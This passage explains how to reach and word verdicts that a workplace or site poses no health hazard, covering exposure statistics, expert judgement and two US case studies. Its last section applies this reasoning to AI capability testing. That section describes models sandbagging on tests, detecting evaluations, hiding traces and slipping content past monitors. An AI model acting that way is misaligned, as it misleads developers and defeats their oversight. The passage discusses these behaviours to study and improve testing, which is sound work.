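A single very low reading can also raise the upper tolerance limit, because it makes exposure look more variable and the formula then allows for higher peaks. If the lowest of the six readings had been 0.01 instead of 0.08, the limit at 70 percent confidence would have risen from 0.74 to 2.5, and the workplace would have failed. An investigator should check a surprisingly low reading for a sampling fault, such as a pump that stopped, as carefully as a high one.

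### The European standard

European hygienists commonly follow EN 689, a standard from CEN, the European standards body. In the text of the standard, *Workplace exposure* (2018), CEN warns that even several measurements below a limit can be insufficient without a statistical test. In February 2024, CEN confirmed the current version, *EN 689:2018+AC:2019* (2018), which includes a correction.

The hygienist begins by listing the chemicals present, including impurities and by-products, and studying how people work. Sometimes this is enough to show that exposure must be far below the limit, for instance because the workplace uses only small quantities. If exposure is probably too high, the employer should reduce it before anyone pays for compliance testing.

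If measurements are needed, the hygienist divides the workers into "similar exposure groups", whose members do similar tasks in similar ways with similar materials. A group can pass a preliminary test with any of these results:

- three measurements below 10 percent of the limit
- four below 15 percent
- five below 20 percent

The group fails if any result is above the limit. If the results neither pass nor fail, the hygienist collects at least six measurements and calculates the upper tolerance limit at 70 percent confidence. The six invented samples would pass this test.

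The 1995 version of the standard allowed a group to pass after one measurement below 10 percent of the limit, while the newer version requires three. Suppose a group's exposure exceeds the limit on 5 percent of shifts and has a GSD of 2.5. One random measurement would be below 10 percent of the limit 19 percent of the time, but three would all be that low less than 1 percent of the time. The newer rule gives less protection when exposure varies more. If the GSD were 4 instead, all three measurements would be that low 12 percent of the time.

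### The British–Dutch method

BOHS and its Dutch counterpart wanted a test that also protects individual workers. Small variations in equipment or habits can give two people with the same job quite different exposures. If one worker in a group of ten exceeded the limit on 40 percent of shifts and the others never did, only 4 percent of the group's exposures would be above the limit, so the group as a whole would comply.

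Their method has five steps, and any valid result above the limit at any stage means that the group fails:

1. **Form the groups**, by watching how people work instead of relying on job titles.
2. **Take three samples** from randomly chosen workers. If all three are below 10 percent of the limit, the group passes for now.
3. **Otherwise, take at least six more**, with two or more from each worker sampled. The group passes if the data show with 70 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of exposures are above the limit. For nine samples, the multiplier is 2.035.
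4. **Compare the workers.** A standard technique called analysis of variance separates the differences between workers from each worker's own variation from shift to shift. If differences between workers make up less than 20 percent of the total variance, the hygienist can stop.
5. **Otherwise, test individual compliance.** The estimated chance that a randomly chosen worker has more than 5 percent of exposures above the limit must be less than 20 percent.

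The comparison in step 4 depends on repeated samples from each worker. Someone who measures nine workers once each cannot tell whether a high result came from a day of unusually high exposure or from a worker who is always highly exposed.

A group of ten with one badly overexposed worker could still pass the last step, because 10 percent is below the 20 percent threshold. BOHS explains that the estimated chance can never be zero when it is calculated from fitted lognormal curves, so some threshold is unavoidable. But an investigator who sees repeatedly high readings for one worker should deal with that worker's exposure even if the group passes.

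BOHS chose 70 percent confidence to balance the risk of failing good workplaces against the risk of passing bad ones when only a modest number of samples is taken. It also stresses that employers must use good controls, such as ventilation, whether or not exposure is below the limit.

### How much the choice of rule matters

D'Errico, Houba and Kromhout (2021) applied different rules to the same data in *Is the New EN689 a Better Standard to Test Compliance*. They used 1,383 measurements of fine dust from 867 workers in the European minerals industry, divided into 210 groups, and assumed a limit of 1 mg/m³.

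| Rule | Groups that passed |
|---|---|
| One sample below 10% of the limit (1995) | 52% |
| Three samples below 10% of the limit (2018) | 32% |
| Full statistical test (1995) | 83% |
| Full statistical test (2018) | 71% |

Most groups that did not pass a preliminary rule went on to further testing rather than failing. The difference between 52 and 32 percent is therefore the share of groups that one low reading would have cleared but that now need more measurements. In the full tests, the share of groups that failed rose from 17 percent under the older test to 29 percent under the newer one. The older test used the best estimate of how often exposure exceeded the limit, while the newer one uses the upper tolerance limit to allow for uncertainty.

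In 158 of the groups, at least one worker had repeated measurements, so the researchers could also apply the British–Dutch test of individual compliance. Differences between workers were large enough to require it in 42 percent of these groups, and 27 percent of the 158 failed overall. Of the same groups, 18 percent failed the older European test and 30 percent failed the newer one.

The study shows that the choice of rule can change the verdict for about one group in eight on the same data. It cannot show which rule was right more often, because nobody knows how often each group's exposure really exceeded the limit. D'Errico and colleagues consider the newer standard an improvement mainly because it requires more measurements.

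### How well experts judge exposure

Many investigators run none of these tests. The recommended strategy for hygienists in the United States is to take 6 to 10 measurements per group, but Vadali, Ramachandran and Banerjee (2011) report in *Effect of Training, Education, Professional Experience, and Need for Cognition* that most assessments use fewer than six or none. In those cases, hygienists rely on professional judgement.

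Researchers have tested this judgement by asking hygienists to place the 95th percentile in one of four categories: below 10 percent of the limit, from 10 to 50 percent, from 50 to 100 percent, or above the limit. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. According to *Use of expert elicitation in the field of occupational hygiene* (Lowry, Fritschi and colleagues, 2022), hygienists in earlier studies chose correctly less than 50 percent of the time when they had measurements and about 30 percent of the time when they had none.

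Vadali, Ramachandran and colleagues tested 49 hygienists from six companies in *Effect of Training on Exposure Judgment Accuracy of Industrial Hygienists* (2012). The hygienists judged exposures for 22 tasks at their own workplaces. They gave an initial opinion, then saw the measurements one at a time and could revise their answer after each. With measurements, they were right 46 percent of the time before training in lognormal distributions and simple rules for estimating the 95th percentile, and 69 percent of the time afterward. In an earlier study, 75 hygienists who watched videos of tasks improved similarly, from 43 to 63 percent.

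Random guessing is a weak baseline here. In 18 of the 22 tasks, the 95th percentile was most likely above the limit, so always choosing the worst category would have been correct for about 82 percent of tasks. The "correct" answers were also estimates, some based on as few as five measurements. The study is good evidence that hygienists often misread small data sets and that training helps, but the exact percentages may not apply to workplaces with lower exposures.

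A likely cause of the errors is that people expect exposures to be spread evenly around an average, and so underestimate the peaks. AIHA, the US industrial hygienists' association, says that judgements tend to underestimate risk. AIHA's *Faulty Judgment* (2021) also says that experience may make hygienists overconfident if they do not regularly check their judgements with statistical tools.

The errors do not always go in the same direction, however. Lowry and colleagues asked four certified hygienists with long mining experience to estimate dust exposures for four jobs at Australian iron ore mines, then compared their estimates with hundreds of measurements. All four overestimated the most common exposure for every job and every type of dust. Four volunteers are too few to represent the profession, but an investigator can't correct an expert's estimate by assuming it is too low.

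### Combining judgement with a few samples

Bayesian methods combine judgement with measurements. The hygienist first states how probable each exposure category is, based on the materials, the ventilation and experience of similar workplaces. Software then calculates how well each category fits the measurements and updates the probabilities.

A simplified version needs only the table of pass rates above. Suppose a hygienist thinks a workplace exceeds the limit on either 0.4 percent of shifts (good) or 10 percent (bad), and gives the bad case a 20 percent chance. The workplace then passes a six-sample test at 70 percent confidence. A good workplace would pass 77 percent of the time and a bad one 15 percent, so the chance that this one is bad falls to about 5 percent. A colleague who started at 50 percent would end up at about 16 percent.

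BOHS calls the approach potentially powerful and thinks it could quickly identify which groups are likely to have trouble complying. But it objects to using the method to demonstrate compliance, because an enforcement officer may not accept an employer's professional judgement as evidence. Without that judgement, the method is much like putting a few samples into ordinary software, and the results are again very uncertain.

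The starting opinion can change the result considerably. *Bayesian Hierarchical Framework from Expert Elicitation* (Made, Kandala and Brouwer, 2023) combined measurements for ten jobs in South African coal mines with the opinions of six experts, with older measurements, or with a neutral starting point. For pump attendants, the probability that the 95th percentile of exposure was above the limit was 80 percent with the neutral starting point and 73 percent with the older measurements. With the experts' opinions, it was more than 99.9 percent for every job.

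The experts' pessimism would probably not have changed the decision for the pump attendants, since all three calculations indicated excessive exposure. Experts who were just as confident but too optimistic could have caused more harm.

Simpler rules have similar weaknesses. Earlier British government guidance advised employers that their controls were "probably good enough" if results were below a third of the limit, without specifying how many results they needed. BOHS calculates that readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 against a limit of 1 leave more than a 30 percent chance that at least 5 percent of exposures are above the limit. The rule works with a dozen or more samples from the most exposed workers, but with that many samples the full test takes no more effort.

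### Choosing where and when to sample

The formulas for tolerance limits assume that the hygienist chooses workers and shifts at random. Random samples describe the group well, but they can miss something rare. Six random samples have a 74 percent chance of missing a task that workers do on 5 percent of shifts. Samples from six random places on a site have the same chance of missing a hot spot that covers 5 percent of it.

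The hygienist can instead sample the worst case, such as the worker closest to the oven on the busiest day. If even those readings are low, everyone else's exposure is probably low too. This takes fewer samples but works only if the hygienist has identified the worst case correctly, and BOHS warns that a mistake creates false confidence. Instruments that give immediate readings can show where the strongest sources are. The hygienist can also look for infrequent tasks, such as cleaning or maintenance, that may cause high exposures.

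It often makes sense to take both random and worst-case samples, but the investigator should analyse the two sets separately. Pooling them would make the group's 95th percentile look too high, while averaging the worst-case readings with many random ones could hide a dangerous task.

The sampler's position also matters. CEN requires the use of personal samplers whenever possible. Workers wear these close to the nose and mouth. A sampler on a wall can still help check whether fumes spread across the room.

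Samples from a single unusual day are especially misleading because they often look precise. If the workshop's six samples all came from one quiet afternoon, they might all be close to 0.15 mg/m³, with a GSD of 1.1. The upper tolerance limit at 95 percent confidence would be 0.21 mg/m³, far below a legal limit of 1, but the samples would give no information about how exposure varies between days.

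Hewett prefers to spread samples randomly over the whole period rather than take them in a short campaign, particularly if production is unusually high or low during the campaign. CEN calls for measurements on enough days to show the pattern of exposure, with attention to night shifts and seasons. For each sample, the hygienist should record the tasks, the state of the ventilation and any unusual events, so that later readers can judge how typical the day was.

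These records also help when one result looks unusual. Hewett advises against removing it unless it came from a gross error or a condition that is clearly unlikely to happen again. In the invented set, dropping the highest reading would lower the estimated 95th percentile from 0.53 to 0.37. If the reading was high because a fan had broken down, it should probably stay, since fans break down repeatedly.

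Even a well-planned survey goes out of date. According to research that Hewett cites, most exposure patterns stay reasonably stable for up to a year. BOHS suggests measuring again after two years if the geometric mean is below 10 percent of the limit, and after three months if it is above 50 percent. In the invented workplace, the geometric mean is 19 percent of the limit, so the suggested interval is one year.

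## Choosing a verdict and wording it

An investigator who has identified the material, found a safe level, checked the method and planned the sampling still has to combine this work into one verdict. Each step leaves some doubt, and a verdict of no hazard is subject to all of it.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the workshop's supplier has now named the withheld ingredient, and the consultant has taken 14 new samples over three months. No result is higher than 30 percent of the safe level. The consultant lists the premises behind a verdict of no hazard, with the remaining doubt about each and a rough chance that it is wrong (the numbers are invented):

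| Premise | Doubt that remains | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant has identified the material well enough | Heating may create compounds that nobody tested for | 10% |
| The safe levels are low enough | One of them rests on a single animal study | 5% |
| The method could have detected a harmful amount | Nobody has checked that the samplers trap the newly named ingredient | 10% |
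| The samples represent the real exposure | None of them covers the cleaning of the oven | 5% |

The fifth premise, that later conditions will resemble the sampled ones, is not in the table because the consultant can make it a condition of the verdict. The verdict then lapses if the recipe, oven temperature or ventilation changes.

The chance that at least one premise is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

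10% + 5% + 10% + 5% = 30%

This rule, which mathematicians call the union bound, holds whether or not the doubts are related. If two premises could fail together, the sum includes that possibility twice, so the total can be too high but not too low. If the four doubts were independent, the exact figure would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 26.9 percent. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 10 percent. Investigators rarely know how their doubts are related, so the sum is the safest figure to use.

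Small doubts about individual premises often add up to more than people expect. The consultant is at least 90 percent sure of each of the four premises but can guarantee only 70 percent confidence that all four are right. To bring the total doubt below 5 percent, the average doubt per premise would have to be below 1.25 percent.

The entries should be best estimates, because adding up cautious upper bounds would exaggerate the doubt. The list also has to be complete, because any premise the consultant forgets is treated as certain.

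The fumes may be harmless even if a premise is wrong and the argument for safety fails, so the 30 percent is not the chance that they are harmful. Suppose the chance of harmful fumes would be one in five whichever premise failed. The chance of harm is then at most a fifth of 30 percent, or 6 percent, ignoring the small chance of harm when all four premises are right.

### Choosing the next test

The list also shows where more money would help most. The next table gives invented costs for four further tests and the doubt that would remain if each one turned out well:

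| Further test | Cost | Doubt before and after | Reduction in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a sampler with a known amount of the new ingredient and send it to the laboratory | $300 | 10% to 1% | 9 points |
| Analyse the heated fumes for unlisted compounds | $4,000 | 10% to 4% | 6 points |
| Take samples while someone cleans the oven | $1,000 | 5% to 1% | 4 points |
| Commission another animal study | $500,000 | 5% to 2% | 3 points |

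The loaded sampler is the best choice because it costs the least and removes the most doubt. If the laboratory finds the right amount, total doubt falls to 21 percent and the chance of harm to at most 4.2 percent. Another 14 samples of ordinary oven work are not in the table because they would hardly affect any of the four doubts.

The ranking can change if some failures are more dangerous than others. For example, an unlisted compound might be much more likely to harm someone than an hour of oven cleaning. The consultant should then multiply the probability of each failure by the chance that it would harm someone before comparing the tests.

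A test is also worth little if no result could change the verdict. ATSDR's *Determining Recommendations and Developing a Public Health Action Plan* includes a sample worksheet on testing children's blood for lead. One of its questions is whether the site's conclusion category would change if the tests found no elevated exposure.

### The verdicts open to a US health assessor

ATSDR's assessors choose among five categories. ATSDR's *Developing Conclusions* groups them under three overall conclusions: health hazard (categories 1 and 2), uncertain health hazard (3) and no health hazard (4 and 5). The agency has renamed the categories since its 2005 manual, which ATSDR's *Determining Conclusions and Recommendations* formed part of:

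| Category | Name in 2005 | Present name | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent public health hazard | Short-term exposure, acute or intermediate hazard | Stop or reduce exposure at once |
| 2 | Public health hazard | Long-term exposure, chronic hazard | Reduce or prevent long-term exposure |
| 3 | Indeterminate public health hazard | Lack of data | Fill the critical gaps |
| 4 | No apparent public health hazard | Exposure, no harm expected | Possibly none |
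| 5 | No public health hazard | No exposure, no harm expected | Probably none |

Categories 4 and 5 need different evidence. Category 5 requires only that nobody comes into contact with the contaminant, for example because nobody uses the groundwater. Category 4 depends on a judgement that people's exposure is too low to harm them, and therefore on all the premises in the consultant's list. The agency's standard wording is therefore that a category 5 exposure "will not harm" people's health, while a category 4 exposure "is not expected to". The best possible verdict for the workshop would be category 4, because the workers breathe the fumes.

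Assessors give each route of exposure its own verdict, and they can give different verdicts for different periods. If a town has switched from contaminated wells to a clean municipal supply, the assessor might report a past hazard but no current one. ATSDR sets no numerical threshold for any category and leaves the choice to professional judgement.

### Limited data and the "indeterminate" verdict

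Category 3 is for sites where critical information is missing. ATSDR's *Public Health Conclusion Categories*, an appendix to the 2005 manual, discouraged assessors from using it freely. It encouraged assessors with some data, "even limited data", to choose another category where possible and explain the data's limits in the text.

There were good reasons for this advice. Residents who ask whether their water is safe learn little from "indeterminate", and an assessor who fears criticism can always find another gap in the data to justify that verdict. The verdict was also common. According to ATSDR's *FY 1999 Agency Profile and Annual Report*, the agency classified 27 percent of the sites it assessed that year as indeterminate or potential health concerns.

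But the advice treated the alternatives to category 3 alike, even though some are much harder to justify with limited data. Although one reliable sample can show that a well contains a dangerous amount of arsenic, a clean one cannot show that the well is safe, since the other premises may still be wrong. An assessor with little data can therefore often justify category 1 or 2, but rarely category 4. A reader who sees the category without the explanation of the data's limits may not know that very little evidence supports the reassurance.

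The current manual, which ATSDR describes as an update of the 2005 one, keeps category 3, but its instructions on choosing a category no longer encourage assessors to avoid it. It provides wording for this verdict, saying that the agency "cannot currently conclude" whether the exposure could harm people's health. The assessor can add who is gathering the missing information, or why it will never be available. ATSDR's *Overview of Limitations, Conclusions, and Recommendations for Public Health Actions* also lists the limitations of the sampling and other data as the first factor to consider, while the corresponding list from 2005 did not include them.

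This is an improvement, although assessors still have to decide which gaps are critical. With the total doubt at 30 percent, one assessor might put the workshop in category 3 and another in category 4, even if they agree about the fumes, because they differ about how much doubt is acceptable.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In a passage quoted by Wavell, Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should demand much more confidence in the claim about the drug, because a mistake there could kill someone.

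A simple calculation makes the idea precise. Let *h* be the chance that the fumes are harmful. Declaring them harmless has an expected cost of *h* × the cost of false reassurance. Treating them as harmful has an expected cost of (1 − *h*) × the cost of a false alarm. Declaring them harmless is the cheaper choice when *h* is below this threshold:

acceptable chance of harm = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of false reassurance)

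If false reassurance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. The workshop's original 6 percent is above that, but a successful test with the loaded sampler would lower it to 4.2 percent, so the $300 test can change the decision. If false reassurance is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent and the workshop fails either way. For belt buckles, the two mistakes might be equally bad, which would give a threshold of 50 percent.

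In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) used dioxin studies to argue that the consequences of error also matter in decisions scientists make during the research, long before the final verdict. The workshop's consultant makes such a value judgement when choosing between 70 and 95 percent confidence for a compliance test.

In the best-known reply, another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey (1956), agreed that scientists who accept or reject hypotheses have to make value judgements, but denied that accepting or rejecting them is a scientist's job. On this view, the consultant should report a 4.2 percent chance of harm and let others decide what to do. People with different stakes can then use the same figure. The owner may think it low enough to do without a new fan, while a pregnant worker may think it too high to stay at the oven.

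Rudner had anticipated this reply. In stating that the chance is 4.2 percent, the consultant accepts a claim and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Douglas's point adds to the difficulty, because choices made during sampling and analysis have already shaped the number.

Reporting probabilities is still good practice. It lets readers apply their own threshold and makes it harder to present a decision about acceptable risk as a finding about the air. But many readers, such as a family deciding whether to drink the water tonight, also need a verdict. An investigator can give both and explain how the consequences of the two errors affected the verdict. ATSDR partly follows this approach. It chooses a category and recommends, for instance, that someone reduce exposure to arsenic, but leaves the method to whoever will act.

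### What too much caution costs

The acceptable chance of harm is above zero because false alarms can also do serious harm. If they did none, the acceptable chance would be zero and no evidence could justify reassurance. ATSDR may recommend measures such as restricting the use of a water supply and evacuating residents. An evacuation can separate people from their work, schools and medical care, and the loss of tap water after the Elk River spill was costly for local businesses.

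Assessors should weigh the harm an action might do against the harm of not acting. If closing a town's water supply is so disruptive that false reassurance would be only four times as bad as a false alarm, the acceptable chance of harm rises from 5 to 20 percent. ATSDR's list of questions for assessors includes one about the health consequences of not taking an action, but none about the harm the action itself might do.

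Officials often have options between full reassurance and full evacuation. For example, providing bottled water for infants and pregnant women costs far less than closing the water supply, and may protect the people most at risk while a laboratory runs more tests. A cheap precaution makes sense at a much lower chance of harm than an expensive one.

Caution can also delay a verdict indefinitely. Some doubt always remains, so someone can always ask for another study. Meanwhile, residents may be unable to sell their homes, and those who are ill cannot find out whether the contamination was to blame. Under the 2005 manual's sensible rule that "Not all data gaps are data needs," assessors should separate what would be good to know from what they need to reach a conclusion. They can also write down in advance which result would settle the question and when they will decide. If the missing data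 concern past exposure and no longer exist, the assessor should say so plainly rather than promise more research.

### New York's air in September 2001

The collapse of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 covered Lower Manhattan in dust that contained asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. A week later, the EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, was "glad to reassure" New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) concluded that the agency did not have enough data for such a sweeping statement. The table shows when it began sampling the outdoor air for several pollutants and when it had the first results:

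| Pollutant in outdoor air | Sampling began | First results |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 12 September | 13 September |
| Benzene | 16 September | 17 September |
| Cadmium, chromium and manganese | 16 September | 20 September |
| Dioxin and PCBs | 16 September | 28 September |
| Fine and coarse particles | 21 September | 4 October |

On 18 September, then, the agency had no results for most of these pollutants, and nobody had started measuring the particles.

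The asbestos data were also weaker than they looked. Laboratories could not analyse 24 of the first 69 air samples because dust had overloaded the filters. Those samples may have come from the dustiest air, so leaving them out could have made the results look reassuring. A second method counted only fibres longer than 5 micrometres, although a study at the site found that most fibres there were shorter. More than a quarter of the settled dust samples contained over 1 percent asbestos, the agency's benchmark. This was the smallest share the microscope method could measure, not a safe level, and an EPA expert warned in an internal email that dust with half as much asbestos could be just as hazardous.

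EPA officials later told the inspector general's staff that "safe" applied only to long-term illness, the general public, outdoor air, healthy adults and asbestos. The agency's press releases generally distinguished the public from workers at the site, but they left out the other four limits. A parent cleaning dust out of a child's bedroom could not have known from these releases that the reassurance excluded children and indoor air.

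The White House Council on Environmental Quality persuaded the EPA to add reassuring statements to the draft of a 16 September press release and delete cautionary ones, including a sentence about people returning to offices near Water Street. The EPA administrator's chief of staff said the desire to reopen Wall Street was one consideration. Two decades later, a similar edit removed the detection limit from the public statement in East Palestine.

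The EPA replied that the statement responded to public concern about asbestos, that the agency had published its monitoring data, and that coordination with the White House was normal in a disaster. Marianne Horinko, then the acting administrator, told reporters that officials had used their best judgement and the best science available, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA's 9/11 Air Ratings Distorted, Report Says*.

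Later evidence partly supports the agency. In a draft evaluation completed more than a year after the attacks, it concluded that outdoor air was unlikely to have made the general public ill after the first few days. Independent experts generally agreed that asbestos outside the site's perimeter did not significantly increase long-term risk. Rescue workers fared much worse. In the preliminary results of one study, 78 percent of those sampled had suffered lung ailments. The inspector general thought it might take years to settle whether the outdoor air was safe.

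The narrow claim about asbestos may therefore have been right, but that would not justify a claim made without data on dioxin, particles or children. An accurate statement on 18 September could have said that asbestos in outdoor air looked unlikely to cause long-term illness in the general public, that results for several other pollutants were still to come, and that nobody had yet surveyed people's homes. It would also have given residents a reason to follow the advice on cleaning up dust, which most did not follow.

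### Camp Lejeune's drinking water

For decades, people at Camp Lejeune, a US Marine Corps base in North Carolina, drank water contaminated with industrial solvents. The highest measured levels of two of these solvents were 43 and 280 times the current US limits, according to ATSDR's *Health Concerns at Camp Lejeune*. The base closed its most contaminated wells in 1985.

In its 1997 assessment, ATSDR called past exposure to the water a public health hazard and asked for a study of fetuses and infants, but concluded that the solvents would probably not cause illness in adults. In *Past Exposure to VOC-Contaminated Drinking Water* (2004), the agency defended its conclusion about adults. It was "confident" because many studies of the solvents existed and because its worst-case estimates of exposure were several thousand times lower than the levels of concern in animal studies.

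Even so large a margin protects only against errors in the numbers that went into it. Two of the underlying premises were wrong or unsupported:

- **How long people were exposed.** The agency believed that one of the three affected water systems, Holcomb Boulevard, had carried contaminated water for only 12 days in 1985. It later learned that the people served by this system had been exposed for longer.
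- **What was in the water.** At least one supply well had contained benzene, which causes leukaemia. ATSDR later recognised that the information on benzene belonged in the body of the assessment and not in an appendix. According to ATSDR's *1997 Public Health Assessment Factsheet*, the assessment should also have stated that there were too few data to rule out earlier exposure to benzene.

In 2009 the agency withdrew the assessment. INDY Week's *Camp Lejeune water studies flawed feds withdraw health assessment* reported that the agency "could no longer stand behind the accuracy" of the drinking-water evaluation. Its position on adults changed from "not likely" to insufficient information. The replacement, ATSDR's *Camp Lejeune Drinking Water* (2017), appeared 20 years after the original. According to ATSDR's accompanying fact sheet, the chemicals could have harmed people who, between 1950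 and 1985, worked in the laundries or dining operations at Hadnot Point or swam in its indoor training pools.

The 1997 verdict left some questions open, and work on them helped to correct conclusions it had treated as settled. To study birth defects and childhood cancers, ATSDR had to reconstruct who had drunk which water and when. According to its *Camp Lejeune Update* (2007), the agency had firm evidence of contamination in the Tarawa Terrace system only from 1982, but its model traced the contamination back to 1957. The same work helped to reveal the longer exposure at Holcomb Boulevard. If the assessment had declared the water harmless for everyone, the agency might not have done the study.

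### Wording the verdict

Both reassurances would have been easier to defend if they had been narrower. ATSDR's *Developing Documents* warns assessors against overly broad conclusions and asks them to state who was exposed, to what, how, when and where. It also asks them to give a comparison whenever they call a level "low" or "high".

The list of what nobody tested should appear next to the verdict, since a reader may never reach an appendix. The verdict should also include whom it covers and when it expires. According to ATSDR's *Types of Sampling Data*, the results of the agency's own exposure investigations apply only to the places and people tested. The same is true of most small surveys.

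The verdict also needs a rule for when to reopen it. The 2005 categories call for reassessment if new data suggest harmful exposure. Reports of symptoms should count too, because people can react to a substance that no laboratory tested for. Many of these reports will be false alarms, since headaches and coughs are common. ATSDR's *Evaluate Site-Specific Health Effects Data* suggests comparing the rate of illness among exposed people with the rate in a reference population, but a workshop with four employees is too small for that. The consultant can instead agree in advance on a pattern that will prompt new tests, such as symptoms that ease on days off.

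If the loaded sampler had failed its test, the consultant should have written that it was not currently possible to conclude whether the fumes could harm the workers. Assuming that it passed, the verdict might read:

> From March to May 2026, the four adults who work at the resin oven wore air samplers on 14 randomly chosen shifts. The laboratory measured the two hazardous ingredients named by the supplier. The highest result was 30 percent of the safe level, and the method can measure less than a tenth of that level. We do not expect breathing these two ingredients during ordinary oven work to harm these four people. We estimate that the chance of the fumes being harmful despite these results is no more than about 4 percent, and nearly half of that comes from compounds we did not test for. We accepted this much doubt because we judged missing a hazard to be 19 times as bad as installing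 an unnecessary fan. We did not test for compounds that form when the resin is hot, and we did not measure exposure during oven cleaning or through the skin. The safe level for one ingredient comes from a single animal study that did not include pregnancy, so this conclusion does not cover pregnant workers. The conclusion expires in May 2027, or earlier if the recipe, the oven temperature or the ventilation changes. We will reopen it if a new sample exceeds the safe level, if new research lowers that level, or if two workers report the same symptom within a month and it eases on their days off. Workers can report symptoms to the person named below without a doctor's diagnosis.

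## Judging that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability

Before releasing a new AI model, its developer may conclude that the model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The evidence is mostly tests that the model failed. Engineers cannot confirm the conclusion by inspecting the model, because training stores its abilities in billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Like the workshop's consultant, the developer has a limited number of negative results about something only partly known.

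### The five premises applied to a model

A failed test is the reassuring result here, like a reading of "not detected". It supports a claim of inability only if five premises hold, which correspond to the consultant's:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The testers have identified the system they are judging | They test the bare model, but people use it with web access, memory and other tools |
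| Someone has defined how much ability is dangerous | The threshold is vague, or its wording changes between models |
| The tests would have revealed the ability | The testers gave poor instructions, or the model underperformed on purpose |
| The tasks represent real use | The model answers written questions, but the danger lies in laboratory work |
| Later use will resemble the tests | Someone builds better tools for the model, or the developer updates it |

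A model is in some ways easier to test than the air in a workshop, because testers can copy it exactly, start every test from the same state and repeat the test thousands of times. But its abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, calls them "jagged" because leading systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model's failure at one task therefore reveals less about similar tasks than a person's failure would.

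The comparison with chemicals fails in two other ways. Developers are always trying to make models more capable, whereas nobody is trying to make the resin more toxic. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, which a chemical cannot do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest model produced text saying it might be being tested more often than the company's other recent models did.

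### How testers look for an ability

Testers check for an ability by choosing tasks that require it and counting how often the model succeeds. They usually cannot set the dangerous task itself, so they use harmless ones that need similar skills. A computer can grade some of these. For others, people work with the model for hours or days, and experts grade the results. The testers then compare the score with a pass mark or with human scores.

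Success at a hard task is strong evidence that a model has the ability, because luck rarely explains it. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the testers may not have brought it out. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform at its best. A test with poor elicitation can miss an ability the model has, just as an air sampler can miss a substance it does not trap.

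A model can fail a test because of vague instructions, a missing tool, such as a program for analysing data, or too little effort. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five. A tester who runs it once will see it fail 80 percent of the time. A user who runs it ten times and can recognise a correct answer will get one 89 percent of the time.

Refusals can also hide an ability, because a model that declines a request may still be able to fulfil it. Developers therefore test versions that rarely refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model, describes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

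Testers can run a positive control, as chemists do, by giving the same instructions and tools to a model known to have the ability. If that model fails too, the set-up is at fault. For an ability that no model has yet shown, testers can only try an easier task of the same kind, or see whether human experts succeed under the same limits.

Better elicitation does not help if the tasks are a poor guide to real use. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped to shape, says that standard tests cannot capture the complexities of the real world. It also notes that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple design choices.

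### Underperforming on purpose

A model could also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call "sandbagging". It might do so if training had given it a goal that a low score would help it achieve. Repeating the test would not help, because the model could fail every time for the same reason.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a 10 percent chance that a model with the ability would hide it in every test. Coverage in the workshop formula is then 0.9, and the chance that the model has the ability remains at least 2.4 percent, however many tests fail to find it.

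To underperform convincingly, a model has to recognize that it is being tested and that a low score would help it. A weak model cannot do this, so failing a test is better evidence that a weak model lacks an ability than that a strong one does. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. They conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder and that dangerous abilities could go undetected.

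Developers look for signs of sandbagging in what a model writes as it works. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances. For an earlier model, it had a grader check a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these reports. If a check of that size found nothing, the rule of three would put the share of transcripts with visible signs below 0.3 percent, but it would not limit how much sandbagging could occur without visible signs.

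Mowshowitz doubts that models will keep revealing such intentions in writing and expects the method to fail when it matters most. Anthropic concedes part of this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which lists among its limitations that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

### DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published one for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in two steps:

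1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with unintended goals) would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings, and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The evidence for the second step came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests gave the model tasks such as hiding traces of its actions or getting forbidden content past a monitoring system. The model did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed most of the situational awareness tests.

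The argument is appealing because a model that lacked either ability would be safe. If the tests left a 20 percent chance that the model had each ability, and these chances were independent, the chance that it had both would be 4 percent. But a single flaw could affect both sets of tests. For example, if there were a 10 percent chance that the model had both abilities and hid them, the chance that it had both would be at least 10 percent.

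### The reviewers' six objections

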